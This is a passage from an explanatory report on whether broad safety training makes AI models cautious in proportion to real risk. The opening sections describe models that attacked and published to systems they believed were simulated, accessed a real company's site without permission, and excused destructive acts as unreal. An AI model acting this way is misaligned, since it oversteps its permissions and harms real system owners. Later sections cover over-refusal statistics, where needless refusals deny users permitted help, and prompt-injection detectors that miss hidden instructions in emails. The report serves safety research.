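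The model also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems, even as the evidence that the systems were real grew. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model about this possibility. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less when asked why it was going ahead anyway. Because the questions were added later, the answers don't record what the model believed at the time, but they give no sign that its doubt increased in an unfamiliar situation.

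Even if the model had doubted that the target was simulated, it might still have attacked. When the researchers added evidence of a real network just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. A line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet did stop the original attack, though in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

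Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder about the limits of the task came last in its context, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. This suggests that the model's own recent actions can outweigh an explicit instruction.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly identified the company as real but acted as though it had permission. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference, lowering the share of replays in which the model interacted with the site from 69% to about 67%. A banner on the company's system forbidding access reduced the share to about 23%, and most of the remaining interactions involved reading without changing anything. A note from the operator reduced it to zero. Even a model that perfectly distinguished tests from reality would have needed to check whether the attack was authorized.

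Safety scenarios may have contributed to Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation, but the evidence is indirect. Anthropic says that because many of its training environments are simulated, its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that nothing was real. Most of these episodes were flawed computer-use tasks, not safety scenarios, and they became rarer over training. The model had also been told in the exercise that it had no internet access, so its belief was reasonable at the start. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

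Anthropic's training experiment suggests that a wider variety of safety environments is better. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with some early environments meant to teach respect for boundaries. In these environments, the task is impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic dropped them from the final version, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, but it now considers that decision a mistake.

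In the later experiment, researchers took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it a broader set of alignment environments. They scored its reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 in 12 simulated scenarios that tempt a model to explain away a rule or an inconvenient fact. The average was about 5.2 before the extra training and 2.8 after it, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Variety helped here, but several of the test scenarios, such as an exercise with no permitted solution, require the same response as the new environments, which is to stop when the task can't be done within the rules. The result doesn't show whether the training would help with a danger that requires a different response.

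The incidents can't show whether broad safety training makes agents more careful. They were seven runs by four differently trained models, all in exercises built by one outside partner, with the usual cybersecurity safeguards turned off. No model with narrower safety training faced the same situations. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, but the search did not measure how often a model met a similar conflict and stopped. Still, broad safety training did not prevent these failures, and Anthropic's tests before release did not predict them.

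Anthropic has since recreated such exercises with a simulated internet. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models took these actions only after stating that the environment was a simulation. This time they were right, so the test can't show what they would do if they mistook a real network for a simulation.

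## Does wider safety training match caution to the real risk?

Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, but judging the model's calibration requires many such estimates. Most studies of safety training record only what a model did, so they can't show whether its caution matches the risk.

### Where the probability comes from

A guard model produces a probability as a by-product. Before it writes its verdict, it computes a logit for each possible word. Developers take the logits $z$ of the two verdict words and convert them:

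$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}}+e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}.$$

A chatbot can also state its confidence as a number, and the calibration of that number can change differently from the calibration of its answer probabilities. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models with versions trained to follow instructions. On school science questions, Llama 3.1 8B got 82.2% right both before and after this training, while its average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%. This improved the calibration of its stated confidence, which had been far too low. On a broader set of academic questions, Mistral 7B's accuracy also barely changed, but the calibration error of its answer probabilities rose from 1.2% to 22.3%. None of these questions concerned safety, but a developer who checks one kind of confidence can't assume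 that the other is well calibrated.

A refusal comes without a number. Developers can sample many answers to the same request, as Wang, Qin and colleagues did, and treat the share of refusals as a rough measure of how risky the model finds it. But refusing a harmless request isn't always a calibration failure. Suppose that answering a harmful request costs $C_{\text{harm}}$ and refusing a harmless one costs $C_{\text{refuse}}$. If the probability of harm is $p$, refusing is the better choice when

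$$p > \frac{C_{\text{refuse}}}{C_{\text{refuse}}+C_{\text{harm}}}.$$

If harm is 19 times as bad as a needless refusal, a chatbot should refuse any request with more than a 5% risk of harm. A perfectly calibrated chatbot would then refuse every request with a 10% risk, and nine in ten of those refusals would be needless. Over-refusal is a calibration problem only if the model rates requests as riskier than they are. Otherwise, the developer has chosen a cautious threshold, or the model can't do something milder than refuse, such as ask what the user wants the answer for.

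### How reliable are guard models' probabilities?

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 collections of prompts and responses. The guards made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. For prompts, WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error, at 14.4%, and Meta's original Llama Guard had the highest, at 28.5%. Errors also varied greatly between collections. Llama Guard's was 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behaviour.

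On prompts containing jailbreaks, WildGuard had a high F1 score of 92.8% but also a high calibration error of 34.9%. Most of that error must have come from too little confidence in correct verdicts. The F1 score means that at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the calibration error than the share of wrong verdicts, so at least 21 of the 34.9 points must come from underconfidence. If the published figures are right, WildGuard became less sure under attack, as the recognition hypothesis predicts, but mostly on attacks that it caught.

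The same study offers some evidence about variety in training. The researchers split the jailbreak test by which of ten chatbots wrote each response. They say WildGuard and two HarmBench classifiers were trained on responses from a more diverse set of models than the Llama Guard and Aegis guards were. Averaged over the ten chatbots, the first three had calibration errors of 19% to 20%, compared with 25% to 32% for the Llama Guard and Aegis guards. But the test was the HarmBench classifiers' own validation set, and one of those classifiers had an error of 52.5% on responses from another collection.

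Newer guards have similar problems. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured average calibration errors between 8.8% and 25.8% for 13 guards on seven collections. Qwen3Guard-8B's error ranged from 3.2% on one collection to 26.9% on another.

The best calibrated was their own LLaDA-Guard, which doesn't predict a verdict directly. It hides some of the words in a message $x$ and measures how well it can fill them in, first on the assumption that the message is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe:

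$$s = \log p(x\mid\text{unsafe}) - \log p(x\mid\text{safe}).$$

The sigmoid of $s$ gives the probability that the message is unsafe. Lek and colleagues argue that a guard trained only to predict verdicts can rely on a few telltale words, whereas theirs has to account for the whole message. They trained it on 40,000 examples from two public collections, but describe the usual training mixtures for guards as large and often proprietary. Its good calibration therefore probably comes more from its training method than from broad safety data, although its underlying language model also differs. Its error still exceeded 14% on three of the seven collections.

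Reasoning can make a guard's probability scores less useful. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards for images and text. The one that gives only a label had a calibration error of 4.3%. The one that reasons first gave 99.8% of cases a score of almost exactly zero or one. This left almost no room to adjust the threshold, so when false alarms were limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Such a guard has probably reached a conclusion in its reasoning before it writes the verdict, so the verdict's probability reveals little about any earlier uncertainty.

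Another approach is to have a second model estimate whether the guard is right. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested such models on 13 datasets they weren't trained on. They did better than assuming the guard is always right, but even the best pairing had a calibration error of 20.6 percentage points.

### A good average that hides one hazard

A good average can hide missed dangers, as it did for the hypothetical robot that flagged nothing. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) reports a real case involving detectors of prompt injection. In one test, emails and tables contained 60 hidden instructions to spread scams or misinformation. The test also included 778 harmless documents.

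One of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 detectors had a low calibration error of 0.062 over the whole test, but its error on the 60 attack documents alone was 0.907. The ideal score for an attack is 1, so the detector must have given these documents an average risk of about 9%.

The two figures are compatible because most of the documents being averaged are harmless. If the detector gave all 778 harmless documents a perfect score of zero, only the 60 attacks would add to the total gap. Their gaps add up to 60 × 0.907 = 54.4, and dividing that by all 838 documents gives 0.065, close to the published figure. The table shows what would happen if attacks were rarer and the detector scored them the same way.

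| Share of documents that are attacks | Calibration error, all documents | Calibration error, attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2% (as in the test) | 0.065 | 0.907 |
| 1% | 0.009 | 0.907 |
| 0.1% | 0.0009 | 0.907 |

When a detector misses a hazard, its overall error looks better the rarer that hazard is. Biswas proves that, in general, $m$ confidently missed attacks among $N$ cases can add at most $m/N$ to the overall error. A new hazard will usually be rare at first, so an average over everyday traffic is least informative when developers most need a warning.

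Biswas also measured how confident the detectors were when they missed an attack, which few of the studies in earlier sections recorded. Across three detectors and several kinds of attack, the share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, but the average confidence that a missed attack was harmless was always between 99% and 100%. The coverage hypothesis predicts this, but the alarm threshold could also explain part of it. A miss is a score below the threshold, so if the threshold is very low, every miss is confident by definition. The error of 0.907, however, doesn't depend on the threshold. Biswas tested released detectors and didn't control their training. "Unfamiliar" here therefore means unlike the direct attacks in the benchmark that set the threshold, and the results can't show whether broader training would have helped.

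### Variety with and without a penalty for overconfidence

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that in *UniGuard*. They took 1,000 safety cases from public datasets and presented each in up to five formats: a user's prompt, a chatbot's response, a longer conversation, a record of an agent using tools, and a record of several agents working together. They fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard model on these reformatted cases, then tested it on three benchmarks with unfamiliar log layouts or safety policies.

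The researchers varied two additions to the training separately. One taught the guard to represent different versions of the same case similarly. The other penalized the guard when its confidence didn't match how reliably it judged the case. The table shows results averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Training | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original guard | 23.6 | 43.4% |
| Varied formats only | 55.7 | 32.8% |
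| Varied formats, matching representations | 69.2 | 30.0% |
| Varied formats, confidence penalty | 48.2 | 8.4% |
| Varied formats, both | 68.7 | 7.9% |

Training on varied formats more than doubled the guard's F1 score but left a calibration error of about 33%. Matching the representations improved detection further but hardly changed calibration. With the confidence penalty alone, the guard was worse at detecting danger than with varied formats alone, but its confidence was much closer to its accuracy. In this experiment, detection and calibration were largely separate skills that each needed their own training.

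The penalty does depend on variety, because it uses the other versions of a case to judge how far to trust the guard. Let $c$ be the guard's confidence in its verdict on one version, and let $r$ be the average probability it gives the correct label on the others. Apart from small tolerance margins, the penalty is

$$\lambda_{\text{over}}\max(0,\,c-r)^2 + \lambda_{\text{under}}\max(0,\,r-c)^2,$$

with a larger weight on overconfidence. Suppose the guard is 98% sure about the agent version of a case but gives the correct label only 60%, 70% and 80% on three other versions. Then $r$ is 70%, and training pushes the 98% down towards it.

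The result is encouraging, but the test was narrower than it may sound. The training data already included records of agents, so one benchmark was new mainly in how it formatted them. The researchers explicitly don't claim that the guard would handle entirely new areas of safety. A low average error also doesn't show that a guard is less confident about the particular dangers it misses, as the detector in Biswas's test illustrates.

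Varied wording seems to have a similar, partial effect. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes training that makes guard models less sensitive to paraphrasing. The training cut the calibration error of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40%, but the error was still between 0.23 and 0.29.

### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Overconfidence also causes false alarms. PHTest is a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. The table, again using results from Lek and colleagues, compares how many of these prompts six guards allowed with how well the guards did on six other collections. Most of those collections contain both safe and unsafe cases.

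| Guard | F1 on other collections | Harmless PHTest prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 35.7 | 98.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.1 | 94.8% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.9 | 87.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8 | 80.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.8 | 77.0% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 70.1 | 27.9% |

ShieldGemma allowed nearly all the harmless prompts in PHTest, but its low F1 score shows that it also missed many real dangers. Among the guards with good F1 scores, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard still flagged about a fifth or more of the harmless prompts.

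Suspicious words seem to contribute to false alarms. NotInject contains harmless prompts with words common in prompt injections. As the number of these words per prompt rose from one to three, Granite Guardian's false alarms rose from 1.8% to 10.6% and Qwen3Guard's from zero to 3.5%. Granite's average confidence in its false alarms was only 61% to 71%, so a developer could have sent many of them to a person for review. The coverage hypothesis predicts that false alarms will be concentrated, as they are here, on prompts that resemble known hazards.

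In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, adding contrasting harmless examples to the training data greatly reduced needless refusals, but the test requests were made by the same method as the training data. WildGuard was also trained on harmless prompts, yet it still flagged 23% of the prompts in PHTest. Contrasting examples work well for the kinds of harmless look-alikes they cover, but models can still mistake new kinds for harmful requests, just as they can miss new hazards.

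A remedy that reduces false refusals on one benchmark can increase them on another. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, compared several remedies on a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. One remedy, which changes how the model picks its words, raised the model's score for answering harmless XSTest prompts from 51% to 78% but lowered its score on OR-Bench, another test of over-refusal, from 76% to 43%. A better score on a single benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to tell harmless requests from dangerous ones.

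### Many prompts, one refusal

That study mainly examines the replies in safety data. Developers collect many kinds of harmful prompts but often pair them with nearly identical refusals. In WildJailbreak's replies, only 4.8% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general training data. Two other safety collections were less repetitive, at 10.3% and 15.2%. Fine-tuning usually trains a model to predict the reply, not the prompt, so varied prompts don't make up for repetitive replies. The researchers argue that the model memorizes a few stock refusals and then uses them too readily.

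Researchers tested the effect of safety data by training models on 100,000 examples each and varying the share that concerned safety. The models refused 63% of harmless prompts when trained with no safety data, 84% when it made up 40% of the examples, and 97% when it made up all of them. The models also predicted the wording of refusals more easily than that of ordinary replies, which the researchers interpret as overconfidence.

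The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. Adding safety data also gave the model more refusals and fewer ordinary answers to learn from, which could make it refuse more often however varied the refusals were. The false refusal rate was 63% even without any safety data, which suggests that many of the false refusals had another cause. Stock phrases are also easy to predict, so once a model has written "I'm sorry, but", the next words are nearly certain even if it was unsure whether to refuse.

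As a remedy, the researchers added a training term that controls how widely the model's internal features vary, and left the training replies unchanged. This raised the XSTest score from 51% to 86% and the OR-Bench score from 76% to 87%. However, their introduction says the term penalizes variation concentrated in a few directions, while their formula rewards it. The improvement is therefore poor evidence for their explanation. A more direct test would keep the prompts and the share of safety data fixed and vary only the wording of the refusals.

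It is also unclear whether repetitive wording generally goes with overconfidence. Proskurina and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models' explanations of their answers more alike, but changes in their variety didn't consistently match changes in calibration.

### Correcting confidence with familiar data

Developers often calibrate a model after training by comparing its confidence with its results on labelled data and adjusting the confidence. This correction may not suit unfamiliar inputs. Dale, Li and colleagues studied this in *When Active Learning Fails* (2025), using models that predict properties of materials. They left all compounds containing fluorine out of training, corrected the uncertainty estimates using familiar compounds, and applied the same correction to the fluorine compounds. In one task, the average prediction error was 0.036 on familiar compounds and 1.091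 on fluorine compounds. The uncorrected estimates better reflected the uncertainty on unfamiliar compounds, and the correction sometimes made the estimates worse.

In an invented example, several models' predictions for familiar compounds typically differ by 0.10, while their errors are around 0.04, so a correction multiplies every uncertainty estimate by 0.4. For a fluorine compound, the predictions differ by 0.5 and the error is 1.1. The uncertainty estimate of 0.5 is already too low, and the correction lowers it to 0.2, which weakens the partial warning from the models' disagreement.

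Guard models show a milder version of this problem. Liu, Huang and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on XSTest and applied it to other datasets. This lowered the average calibration error of most guards by at most a few percentage points, but it raised the error of MD-Judge, the best calibrated guard for responses, from 11.4% to 14.5%.

### A calibrator for unfamiliar tasks

Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, tried to teach calibration more generally. They trained a small separate network, the calibrator, on the predictions of three language models on ten classification tasks, then tested it on four other models and eight other tasks.

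The language model first works through labelled examples of the new task in its prompt, predicting each answer before seeing the label. The calibrator receives only a few numbers for each example, mainly how confident the model was and whether its previous answer was right. It uses these to estimate the chance that the next answer will be right. If the model has been 95% sure each time but wrong on a third of the examples, the calibrator can learn to give a lower estimate.

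The calibrator worked well across tasks. For Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, it cut the average calibration error from 25.7% to 7.2%. On a safety task that used WildGuard's data, the error fell from 46.5% to 9.3%. Training the calibrator on half as many datasets raised the average error over three models from 5.4% to 5.8%, so variety helped only a little over this range.

The calibrator seems to transfer because it largely ignores what a task is about. When Dhar and colleagues also gave it information about the content of each input, its error on new tasks rose to 8.5%. They also attribute its success to coverage, because the training tasks included most of the patterns of confidence and error that the new tasks produced. But it needs labelled examples of each new task, just as the robot confidence estimates in VLAConf needed labelled runs from each changed benchmark. If those examples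 are all familiar requests, they give the calibrator no basis for lowering the model's confidence when a request involves a new hazard.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can build calibration into the model itself. The usual reward for a reasoning model is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a justified answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtracted a penalty:

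$$R = a - (q-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so the model gets the highest reward by stating its confidence honestly. The remaining $p^2$ is largest for the answer most likely to be correct, so the model has no reason to give worse answers. Without the separate reward for correctness, a model could get a perfect score by giving answers that are certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in them.

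The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often practised with too little evidence. They then tested it on six other datasets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

| Training | Calibration error, training task | Calibration error, other tasks | Accuracy, other tasks |
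|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.53 | 0.40 | 53.3% |
| Reward for correct answers | 0.37 | 0.46 | 53.9% |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% |

Ordinary training improved calibration on the training task but worsened it on other tasks. Rewarding calibration cut the calibration error on other tasks to about half its level before training. The model's confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones on those tasks, with AUROC rising from 0.54 before training to 0.68. So the model learned something about its own reliability that extended beyond the training task, which supports the recognition hypothesis. But its calibration error was still seven times as high on other tasks as on the training task, and Damani and colleagues describe the remaining errors as often high.

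Part of the benefit came from having the model analyze its uncertainty in writing. Leaving out this analysis at test time raised the error on other tasks from 0.21 to 0.26. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis lowered its error only from 0.46 to 0.39, so the reward mattered more than the instruction.

None of the tasks concerned safety, and each model trained on a single kind of problem, so the study can't show whether a wider range of tasks would improve the transfer. The reward also penalizes too much and too little confidence alike, whereas a safety system might need a heavier penalty, like UniGuard's, for confidence that a danger is harmless. In a second experiment, the researchers started with 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty, then trained on mathematics. On other tasks, this lowered the calibration error from 0.25 to 0.18 but also reduced accuracy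 from 50.9% to 43.8%.
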